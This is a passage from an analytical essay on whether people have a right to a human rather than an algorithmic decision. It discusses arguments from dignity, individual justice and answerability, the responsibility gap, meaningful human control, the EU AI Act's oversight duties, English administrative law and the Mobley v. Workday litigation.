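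She also overstates the case against statistics when she writes that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". A patient who is considering an operation wants to know that 90 of the last 100 patients like him survived it. He has a stronger objection if the figure ignores something important about him, but then he is objecting to missing facts, which a human might also overlook.

The harm to the decision-maker is a reason for judges to keep deciding cases, but it is a weak basis for a defendant's right to a human decision, because the defendant has no duty to accept a worse decision to maintain the judge's capacity for moral judgment.

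### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson look for a defence of human judgment that will outlast any improvement in machines. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, sums up their position: in a democracy, whoever passes judgment through the law should also be subject to it. In steps:

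1. Citizens of a democracy are equals who rule themselves.
2. To judge someone under the law is to exercise part of that rule.
3. The judge and the judged remain equals only if they could change places.
4. A machine cannot change places with a defendant, because it has no liberty or home to lose.
5. A machine should therefore not judge citizens.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the jury as their model. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be on trial herself, and this should make her careful. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

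How demanding the third premise is depends on the meaning of "could". The premise is easy to satisfy if it is enough that the same legal code covers everyone. But many human judges don't satisfy it if a judge must face a real prospect of being in the defendant's position. A judge with a secure salary will never apply for housing assistance, and a citizen who rules on deportations cannot be deported.

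Another reply accepts that those who decide should be subject to the same kind of decision, but applies this to the legislators who adopt a system. Legislators who automate benefits decisions may need benefits themselves one day, and would then be subject to the system's decisions. Citizens who automate a decision therefore still rule themselves, much as they do when they install speed cameras that apply to everyone. Defenders of role-reversibility can answer that a camera only measures speed, while deciding whether a parent is fit to keep a child requires someone to judge the particular case. This answer is fair for custody and sentencing, but less persuasive for a benefit that depends on income alone. It doesn't apply to a bank that refuses a loan, because the bank isn't governing anyone.

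### The exceptional case

Reuben Binns, who studies how people interact with computer systems, gives a different reason in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He argues that human judgment serves individual justice, the ideal of deciding each case on its own merits instead of by generalising from other cases:

1. Justice requires that a decision respond to the merits of the particular case.
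2. A rule or a model treats each case as one of a type, and nobody can list in advance every difference that might matter.
3. It takes judgment to notice an unforeseen difference and see that it matters.
4. Systems that generalise from past cases lack this judgment.
5. Someone who has it must therefore be able to look at the case.

Suppose a loan applicant missed three payments because he was in hospital giving a kidney to his sister. The model's data include only the missed payments. A loan officer who hears the reason realises that they are weak evidence of how he will behave next year. The bank could add a field for organ donors, but that would not help the next applicant whose circumstances nobody had anticipated.

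Huq replies that the officer also generalises, from what she knows about people with good excuses. He adds that many laws make such stories irrelevant. If a statute grants a benefit to everyone below a certain income, an official who hears about the kidney cannot take it into account. He is right about fixed rules, but he also suggests that even an open standard, such as dangerousness, turns into detailed rules after thousands of cases, leaving little for a human to add. This is less convincing, because an exceptional case is one that the earlier cases did not cover.

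The philosopher Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends such exceptions against the charge that they are mere inconsistency. A judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice its makers didn't foresee may be following good reasons. Another judge with the same case should then do the same, but judges often don't. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases that were randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Random assignment should give judges similar caseloads, so a gap that wide must come mostly from the judges rather than the applicants.

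The fourth premise is also dated, because it fits models that accept only a fixed list of inputs. A language model can read a letter about a kidney, but experiments are needed to test whether it gives the letter the right weight. GPT-5's perfect score in the car accident cases shows that it follows rules, but doesn't show whether it can identify cases that call for an exception.

Individual evidence does matter in one kind of decision, where a penalty is meant to discourage conduct. Huq borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, infers that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Only the friend would have believed otherwise if the screen had been red. Similarly, if 90 percent of drivers on a road speed and the police fine everyone who uses it, the police are right nine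 times out of ten, but no driver can avoid the fine by slowing down.

Huq treats this loss of deterrence as the state's problem, not the driver's. But the careful driver surely has a complaint too, since nothing he did could have spared him the fine. A speed camera would satisfy that complaint without a human decision, because its fines depend on how people drive.

### Reasons that someone answers for

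Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One treats slaves by trial and error and explains nothing. The other treats free citizens, tells them what is wrong and prescribes nothing until they agree. Tasioulas thinks that a court should resemble the second doctor:

1. The rule of law respects people as agents who can reason about what to do, because it gives them rules they can plan around and officials who keep to those rules.
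2. Full respect requires an official to decide as he does because of the law, and to give the parties the reasons that actually moved him.
3. It also requires someone who has committed himself to the law and can answer to the loser for this particular decision.
4. Present AI systems make no commitments, and the reasons they print may have played no part in producing the result.
5. A machine's ruling therefore lacks something valuable, even when it is legally correct.

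Tasioulas illustrates the second premise with a model that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It was mostly right, but it relied on whether there was snow in the picture. An AI system deciding court cases could likewise reach the right decision for irrelevant reasons and attach a polished legal opinion, which he calls a "fool's gold version" of a justification.

Supporters of automation point out that whoever chose to use the system can answer for it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of accountability from a judge's. An official who approves a system answers in general terms to everyone it affects, while a judge who sends a man to prison takes responsibility for that particular sentence and owes him an explanation.

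His conclusion is more modest than Susienka's. He says that the value of an answerable judge must be weighed against consistency, speed and cost for each type of decision. That value counts in favour of human judges but does not yet establish a right to one.

Meliniotis goes further, arguing that English courts should not enforce a fully automated ruling on a construction dispute, even if both sides had agreed to accept it and the machine is more accurate than any arbitrator. He holds that a binding ruling needs a human author who takes responsibility for it and a process that courts can supervise, and that the parties cannot waive either requirement.

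He also notes that English courts will generally enforce an arbitrator's award that gives no reasons, if the parties agreed to do without them. This is a problem for any argument for human decisions that rests on reason-giving. If an unexplained human award binds the parties, reasons are not what makes it binding, and the argument has to rest entirely on a human having made the award. But an arbitrator who explains nothing, and whom the law largely protects from being sued, answers for very little beyond putting his name to the result. Meliniotis thinks the name matters as a symbol, but two builders who would both prefer the machine's figure may wonder why they should pay for a human's name on the award.

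It is also easy to put a person's name on a decision that an AI system drafted. Meliniotis worries that arbitrators who let an AI system summarise the dispute and draft the decision gradually turn from authors into editors and then into publishers. His argument is therefore an objection to much of what is now called human decision-making, as well as to fully automated decisions.

Avery asks whether a ruling without a human author is law at all. He calls this the "hard" problem, after the philosopher David Chalmers's term for the puzzle of why brain activity comes with conscious experience. Bias and secrecy are "easy" by comparison, because people can imagine what a solution would look like. Some theories he collects hold that law consists of people giving reasons to one another. Others hold that a legal judgment needs someone with their own point of view, who can accept a reason as binding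 on themselves.

A legal positivist, who thinks that law gets its validity from its source, would say that if a legislature authorises a system to issue rulings, those rulings are law. Avery replies that this shows only that the rulings are valid, and leaves open whether people have reason to regard them as legitimate. He doesn't claim to have settled the matter. In practice, a tenant can lose her home under a valid order that she has no reason to respect.

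### Huq's case against the right

Huq examines decisions by the state and sorts the possible justifications for the right into four groups, by whether they concern accuracy, the person affected, the way the state acts, or society at large. (Susienka lists him among the right's supporters, but he argues against it.)

On accuracy, he observes that American law entitles people to a procedure with a tolerable rate of error, not to a correct decision. For predictions, a machine often has the lower error rate, so insisting on humans can lead to worse results. Under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective model for finding defective water pipes, and then found far fewer of them.

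Huq doubts that the people affected by a decision have a right to take part in it for its own sake, since even criminal defendants mostly take part through a lawyer. He also dismisses the hope for mercy because nobody is entitled to it. Tasioulas would disagree, since a sentencing guideline can make repentance a legal reason for leniency, and an offender may then demand that the court consider it.

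Huq's position is harder to defend when a person has relevant information that the system lacks. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems a strong argument for giving everyone in her position access to such an official. Huq replies that people whom the system rightly refused will also seek human review, and that officials will believe some of them.

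Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, as do 200 of the 950 who were correctly refused. Officials reverse 80 percent of the wrong refusals they review, which is 32, and 15 percent of the correct ones, which is 30. The appeals therefore reduce the number of mistakes only from 50 to 48: 18 people are still wrongly refused, and 30 are now wrongly accepted. If officials reversed 20 percent of the correct refusals they reviewed, the total would rise to 58.

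This shows that appeals can do little for accuracy, but it counts every mistake equally. If wrongly refusing someone is three times as bad as wrongly accepting someone, the harm in the first version falls from 150 to 84, and the appeals are well worth having. Huq's best reply is that an undeserving applicant may take a home that a needy family would otherwise have had. That is true of a fixed stock of flats, but less true of a cash benefit that the state pays to everyone who qualifies.

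He also offers evidence from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is a serious reason to worry about discretion, although judges who became less consistent did not necessarily become less accurate.

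As for how the state acts, Huq notes that officials often give no reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a system's designers have reasons, which they build into it beforehand. Finally, he considers how requiring a human decision would affect society. It would slow the state down, which might be welcome if the alternative were fully automatic military drones. It might also keep the law flexible, or curb the power of institutions that own a lot of data. But he thinks an individual right is a poor way to achieve these things, because it relies on scattered people to use it.

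Even if no argument supports a general right to a human decision, a narrower right could still be justified. Huq says that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component. This is a large concession, because even setting the threshold for bail involves a value judgment. He could answer that a legislature should make that judgment and leave only the prediction to the machine, but his position would then depend on the legislature doing so.

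Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one. He means more than statistical calibration. The system must also avoid flawed training data, meet the usual standards of its industry, and respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details of those last three for later work.

Huq's proposed right to a well-calibrated system would do more to fix a bad system than a hurried official would, since one correction helps everybody. But a woman who has lost her benefits cannot tell from her own case whether the system is well calibrated. She would need its error rates and probably an expert, so Huq's doubts about relying on scattered individuals also apply to the right he proposes. A regulator with the power to audit is better placed to enforce it.

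The proposal also gives Taylor little if the system that failed her was a good one. Huq accepts this, saying that it matters whether the system was flawed, not whether it erred in her case. That is reasonable when an error comes from the unavoidable uncertainty of prediction, but hard to accept when it is a plain factual mistake that somebody could quickly correct.

### A better machine and a hurried official

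Defenders of a right to a human decision tend to imagine a thoughtful judge, while critics tend to imagine an excellent machine. The strength of their arguments changes when the machine is in fact more accurate and the human is short of time.

| Argument | The machine is more accurate | The human is a hurried official |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Survives, but has to justify the extra mistakes | Fails if the official never takes in the person's situation |
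| Role-reversibility | Survives | Survives, because the official is still subject to the law |
| Individual justice | Survives where humans spot exceptions that the machine misses | Mostly fails, because spotting an exception takes time |
| Answerable reasons | Survives as one value among several | Survives in part, because the official can answer for the decision but may have thin reasons |

The role-reversibility argument passes both tests, largely because it requires so little of the human official. An official who refuses a claim in three minutes is as subject to the law as one who listens for an hour. Arguments based on greater benefits to the claimant, such as attention to her circumstances, hold only if the agency pays for the time officials need to provide them.

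A hurried official can also be worse than no official. Huq describes how it feels when a powerful stranger examines a person's failings, perhaps in public, and perhaps takes a dislike to them. Welfare claimants already face a good deal of contempt, and some may find a machine less humiliating. In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese adds that some claimants wait years for a human decision, and predicts that people may eventually demand a right to a decision by a machine.

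Tasioulas replies that a human judge can live up to the ideal, even if many don't, and that this possibility is itself valuable. The possibility doesn't help a claimant whose three minutes are already over. The reply is a better argument about what to do next, because an agency can give its officials more time, but no amount of money would turn a present-day system into someone who answers for a decision.

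A right to a human decision can lead to more errors. If officials are wrong in 10 percent of cases and the machine in 5 percent, having humans decide every case means 50 more wrong decisions per 1,000. Few of those 50 people would think that the respect they received made up for the error. Granting the right only on request avoids imposing this risk on anyone, since only people who care about having a human decide would take it. This works less well for bail, where part of the risk falls on people a wrongly released defendant might harm.

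### How fair people find machine judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report two experiments on ordinary people's reactions to machine judges. Participants rated proceedings before a machine judge as less fair than those before a human one. The gap narrowed when the machine judge held a hearing, and when its decision was one people could understand. In some comparisons, a machine judge with these features seemed no less fair than a human judge without them.

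The reasons for the gap matter even more for the philosophical arguments. Participants' doubts about whether the machine would be accurate and thorough explained more of it than doubts about whether the litigant could have a say, or whether the judge would understand the litigant's point of view. Most people's objection, then, seems closer to a worry about quality than to Susienka's worry about respect, and better machines might meet it. (Philosophers can reply that people may undervalue something important.)

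Other results are more favorable to AI. *In AI we trust?* (Theo Araujo and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands about decisions in areas such as health and justice. Respondents worried about automated decisions in general, but when they judged specific ones, they often rated the AI at least as highly as a human expert.

Avery instead measured the moral force that people attribute to a ruling. His participants read about a court's decision on the permitted uses of a public park. The ruling's text was the same for everyone, but he told some participants that the judges had worked alone, some that AI had helped with the research, and some that AI had researched and drafted the ruling and the judges had merely approved it. Participants thought the AI-drafted ruling had less moral authority, was less able to influence people's moral views, and was a weaker sign of what society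 accepts. Using AI only for research also lowered the ratings, but by less. Experiments with statutes gave similar results.

Avery takes this as evidence that human authorship is part of what gives law its authority. The words were identical, so something else must explain the difference. But participants may have assumed that less care went into a ruling that the judges hadn't written, which would fit the findings on machine judges and thoroughness. The difference in perceived authority may also reflect prejudice. If readers gave a ruling less weight when it carried a woman's name, nobody would conclude that women cannot make law. Avery cautions that the studies are few and their samples modest.

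Nearly all these participants were imagining someone else's case. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, has worked with people who have faced sentencing themselves. She reports that they would rather have a human judge than an algorithm, even though they know the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Her report is an observation rather than an experiment, but it suggests that some of these people prefer a human judge for reasons other than accuracy.

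### Analog privilege

If human attention is valuable, some people will get more of it than others. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque uses the title phrase to mean the unearned ability to avoid AI systems and receive personal treatment from humans instead. Her examples include high-profile social media users, whose posts get human review while software removes other people's posts. She also cites child welfare systems that flag families who use publicly funded mental health services, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition never enter the data.

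The privilege is having a choice about technology, rather than avoiding it altogether. Business travellers, for example, were among the first to get automated border gates, and they welcomed them. Lévesque argues that powerful people can join the systems that help them and leave the ones that police them, while others are shut out of the first kind or stuck in the second. She expects this to breed resentment, because harm to some individuals is accepted when a system is accurate enough on average, and everyone can see who is never harmed. She leaves the question of exactly who has the privilege to later research, but notes that it need not follow class lines. A well-paid lawyer, for example, may work under software that tracks his every hour.

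Rich people pay for human treatment, which is some evidence against Huq's suggestion that wanting it may be little more than an aesthetic preference. But they may be paying for favoritism rather than good judgment, as when a private banker bends the rules for a valued client, and no one could make favoritism a right for everybody.

Analog privilege also weakens the defence of machine judges as a form of self-rule. The people who adopt a system can claim to be ruling themselves only if it will judge them too. If they know a phone call will get their own cases to a human, they have less reason to care how the system treats everybody else.

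A right to a human decision could give everyone what the privileged already have, but its effect depends on whether human review is automatic or only on request. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people a year, a quarter of them well off, and has 1,000 hours for human review. If it reviews every case, each gets six minutes. If it reviews cases only on request, those who ask will get much longer, but Huq expects wealth, education and class to influence who asks. Suppose 20 percent of the well-off applicants ask, and 5 percent of the rest, which makes 500 and 375 people. Each of them gets over an hour, and the well-off quarter receives 57 percent of the reviews.

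The agency could instead choose the 1,000 refusals with the most serious consequences and spend an hour on each, whether or not anyone had asked.

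## Control and responsibility: who answers for the outcome

Suppose a benefits agency's system refuses a woman's claim because it infers that she lives with a partner whose income she has not declared. The man at her address is her lodger. The engineers who built the system did not know about her case, the director who bought it relied on their tests, and the clerk who sent the letter had no power to change the result. A right to a human decision would have let her hold a particular person responsible, but that person might not have controlled the outcome.

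### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve blame. The term comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), who argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.
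3. A machine that learns develops its own rules from data, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody can justly take the blame.

One of his examples is an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed.

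The third premise fits the lift better than the benefits system. If the agency freezes its model before using it, it can test the exact version that will decide the claims. The tests will show roughly how many people the model will wrongly refuse, though not which ones. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. But we often hold people responsible for risks without expecting them to know who will get hurt, as when a driver speeds past a school. Similarly, an agency that knows 5 of every 100 refusals are wrong, and does nothing to find them, cannot excuse itself by saying it did not know that this woman's refusal was one of them.

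A responsibility gap does remain if the agency was careful, for example by choosing a system that makes fewer mistakes than its staff did and setting up a quick way to correct them. Perhaps nobody is then to blame for the woman being refused, but the same is true when a careful official makes an honest mistake. Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes bears a loss without blaming anyone, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Having nobody to blame is a serious injustice mainly if it also leaves the woman without her money.

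### Accepting liability in advance

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look harder to close than it is. The agency that chose to use the system can agree beforehand to pay for the system's mistakes. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed something similar for military robots in 2015. They suggested that someone of sufficiently high rank could agree to take responsibility for what a robot does, even if only that agreement connects her to the harm.

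An agreement like this settles who pays and who has to explain, but it is less clear whether it can settle who deserves blame. A father who promises to pay for any window his daughter breaks owes the money when she breaks one, but he hasn't done anything wrong. A director who signs for a system is in much the same position if she chose it carefully, but if she ignored bad test results, she is to blame for that whether or not she signed anything.

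Liability also encourages the agency to improve the system, but only to the extent that mistakes are discovered. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and the agency has promised each of them £2,000 on top of the benefit owed. Better data would halve the mistakes and cost £400,000 a year. If every mistake is discovered, the better data saves £500,000 a year in compensation, which is more than it costs. If only one mistake in ten is discovered, it saves £50,000, and the agency spends less by keeping the old data and compensating the people who find out.

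### Tracking and tracing

Designers could try to build systems that leave no gap in responsibility, rather than assigning it after a harm. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions that a system must meet to remain under human control. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the account to apply more widely. It draws on a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control their actions if they act from a capacity that is their own and responds to reasons.

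The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. In the benefits case, the legislature wanted to count a partner's income because couples share their costs. A system that tracks this reason would treat a partner and a lodger differently. The system in the woman's case fails this condition if it refuses anyone who shares an address with an adult of a similar age. Engineers can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time. Replacing the partner with a lodger should change the result, but changing the claimant's surname should not.

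Tracking depends a good deal on whose reasons count. If the agency's managers mainly want to cut spending, a system that refuses doubtful claims may follow their wishes closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven limit the condition to *relevant moral* reasons, which should exclude the wish to cut spending, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant. The claimant doesn't design or deploy the system, so her reasons count only if the people who design and deploy it consider them.

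The second condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises her own responsibility for its effects. In the woman's case, the engineers understand the model but may know little about benefits law. The clerk knows what a refusal does to a family but not how the model works. The director accepts responsibility in general terms without understanding either. The agency as a whole has the necessary knowledge, but no single person has enough of it to satisfy the condition. The agency could fix this by training one official in both the model and the law and giving her the authority to suspend the system.

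Neither condition requires anyone to look at each claim. A fully automated refusal could therefore be under meaningful human control in this sense, though British data protection law would still class it as a decision without meaningful human involvement. A refusal can also involve a person without being under meaningful human control, as when an official reviews it conscientiously but nobody at the agency understands why the system flagged the claim. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence is not enough for control, since the person's task may consist of "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

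### The moral crumple zone

A person who has little control over an automated system may still get the blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the institution behind it at the expense of the nearest human.

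Elish's main examples are the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed when it was actually stuck open. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. In both cases, public accounts put much of the blame on the operators and less on the design that had misled them or left them unprepared.

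This is compatible with the responsibility gap. If nobody clearly deserves the blame for a harm, people who want a culprit may settle on whoever was closest to it. Clyde similarly complains that institutions expect human reviewers to take responsibility for decisions without giving them any real power over those decisions. His example is social media moderators, who judge only the posts that an AI system selects, by ticking boxes that match the company's policies. He wants the executives and engineers who designed the process to answer for it instead.

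Some people who take the blame are at fault, though, rather than crumple zones. A better pilot might have saved the Air France plane, and an official who signs rulings unread to leave early is at fault. It is fairer to judge people by what a competent person could have done with the same time and information. Suppose a referee in Nevada signs 40 of the 100 wrong drafts he receives. If tests with planted errors show that his colleagues also miss about 40 in every 100, the fault lies with the procedure and disciplining him will not improve it, even though each of his 40 mistakes looks careless to someone who already knows the answer.

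### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a human to oversee it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and some require the human's role to be "meaningful".

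Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. The experiments on overrides partly support him, although the Swedish radiologists seem to have managed well. His second objection is that policies meant to restrain bad tools can make them easier to adopt. If a policy permits an inaccurate, biased or secret tool on condition that a human oversees it, an agency can adopt the tool and point to the human when anyone complains. The tool's faults remain, but the public feels safer and the vendor has someone else to blame.

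The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling on COMPAS fits this pattern, since it let judges use a tool that the justices did not understand and relied on those judges to account for its limitations.

Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. For the benefits system, the agency would have to test whether officials who see the system's recommendations notice when it has mistaken lodgers for partners. If they didn't, the agency could not rely on them as a safeguard.

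This puts the burden on the people who can choose the system, which is clearly better than leaving it with the clerk. But it could block useful tools if agencies have to meet a standard that their existing procedures never met. Lobel's demand for a comparison with human performance is a sensible addition. Justifications may also become mere paperwork, as impact assessments often do, unless reviewers are willing to refuse some.

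### Nine roles for a human

Whether oversight works depends on the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine such roles. The examples below apply them to the benefits agency.

| Role | What the human might do at the benefits agency |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice that the man is a lodger and change the result |
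| Resilience | Stop the system if it begins refusing everyone, and keep payments going |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision easier to accept |
| Dignitary | Listen to the claimant, so that she is more than a file |
| Accountability | Bear the liability or the blame for a bad decision |
| Stand-in | Serve as a sign that the agency has taken human values into account |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
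| Warm body | Keep a job that automation would otherwise eliminate |
| Interface | Help claimants deal with the system |

Lawmakers often require a human without saying which of these roles the person should fill, even though the roles have different requirements. An official who corrects mistakes needs evidence, skill and time. Someone whose role is only to slow the process down needs none of these, and may be more useful the longer she takes. A clerk who sends refusal letters might serve well as an interface with applicants, and the requirement preserves her job, but she cannot correct the decisions. If the agency also makes her accountable for them, she becomes what Elish calls a crumple zone, a person blamed for errors she could not correct.

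Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn that a human and a machine working together may combine the weaknesses of both rather than the strengths. They argue that lawmakers should therefore regulate the whole arrangement rather than simply add a person to it. Experiments have similarly found that such combinations often do worse than the better of the two alone.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more specific than many of the policies Green examined. It classes systems as high-risk if they help decide matters such as jobs, credit or essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article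 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

In Crootof, Kaminski and Price's terms, these are mainly corrective and resilience roles. The duties are sensible, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many mistakes an overseer should catch or how long she should have for each case. It also doesn't clearly require her to review every decision, so an official who monitors the benefits system's results from day to day might satisfy it. Awareness of automation bias, like the warnings on COMPAS scores, may not help her much unless she knows when to doubt the system. Article 27 comes closer to Green's proposal by requiring public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, though it doesn't require public approval.

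Article 14 was originally due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May to postpone the high-risk duties. These would apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the act's list of sensitive uses, which includes lending, hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The deal takes effect only after formal adoption.

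### The Tameside duty to inquire

English law already has a duty that could apply to officials who rely on AI advice. It comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with schools open to all. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, but had little time to select pupils for the coming year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

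The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the same duty applies when an official relies on AI, and that an official who relies substantially on a system should inquire into its suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. (Aziz Huq, who opposes a right to a human decision, is a different author.) The duty could partly fill a gap in British data protection law, whose safeguards for automated decisions don't apply when a human is meaningfully involved.

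The benefits agency needs to establish whether the woman lives with a partner, and the system's flag does not settle that. To judge how much weight to give a flag, the official needs to know how often flags are correct. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 claimants have an undeclared partner. The system flags 180 of them (90 percent), but it also flags 490 of the other 9,800 (5 percent). Only 180 of the 670 flags, or about 27 percent, are correct. An official who has heard only that the system catches 90 percent of undeclared partners will trust its flags far too much.

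The agency could measure this once and tell all its officials, so the duty need not slow every case. If the agency has never measured it, lawyers may also try to use the Tameside duty to challenge that failure. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty as one possible ground for challenging public bodies that fail to collect information about their own work. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may also struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

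The duty to inquire is weaker than it sounds, because the authority makes the first decision about how much to inquire. In a case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made, even if further inquiry would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where a system threatens fundamental rights. Samiul Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, since facts about a system's reliability become central once an official relies heavily on it. That is plausible for the 27 percent figure, because a flag means very little without it. It is harder to say how a court would treat a system that is right 85 percent of the time when the agency had assumed 95.

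None of the cases he relies on concerned AI, but lawyers are already questioning how public bodies use it. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (March 2026) found no adequate assessment of how the tools affected the quality of decisions or how far they discriminated.

One attraction of the Tameside duty is that legal responsibility stays with the public authority, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that a particular clerk was careless.

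### Suing the vendor: *Mobley v. Workday*

When a private employer buys screening software, the employer can say it didn't know how the software worked, and the vendor can say it didn't hire or reject anyone. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination but didn't sue any of the employers.

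In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The agent here is the company, since nobody can sue a piece of software. Her reasoning was roughly this:

1. Federal discrimination law defines an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. A company can be an agent in this sense if an employer hands over a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants.
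3. Mobley plausibly alleged that employers had done this, because the software recommended some applicants and rejected others instead of just applying the employers' own criteria.
4. It makes no difference under the statutes whether the company performs that function with people or with software.

At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin did not find that Workday had discriminated or even that it was an agent.

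She also described a responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. The employers have not discriminated intentionally, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

This is a good argument for covering vendors, but it does not apply to Mobley's surviving claims. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and kept those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing what its software does. The advantage of suing Workday over these claims is more practical, because applicants can challenge one company that has the relevant records instead of hundreds of employers.

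An agent normally works under someone else's control, but employers cannot inspect Workday's proprietary rules, so it is odd to say they control how it screens people. Chang answers that the common law requires only a right to control, which an employer keeps even if it never uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Some of these are powers that any customer has over any supplier, so they can't be what makes Workday an agent. The theory depends mainly on its second step, the delegation of a hiring function, so Chang excludes vendors that only supply a tool, such as a database that doesn't score applicants.

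Holding the vendor liable doesn't release the employer. Connecticut has gone further and, since 1 October 2026, has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

In June 2026, Judge Lin widened the case against Workday by letting claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software screens out disabled people by using signs such as employment gaps (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out that under California law Workday would answer for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

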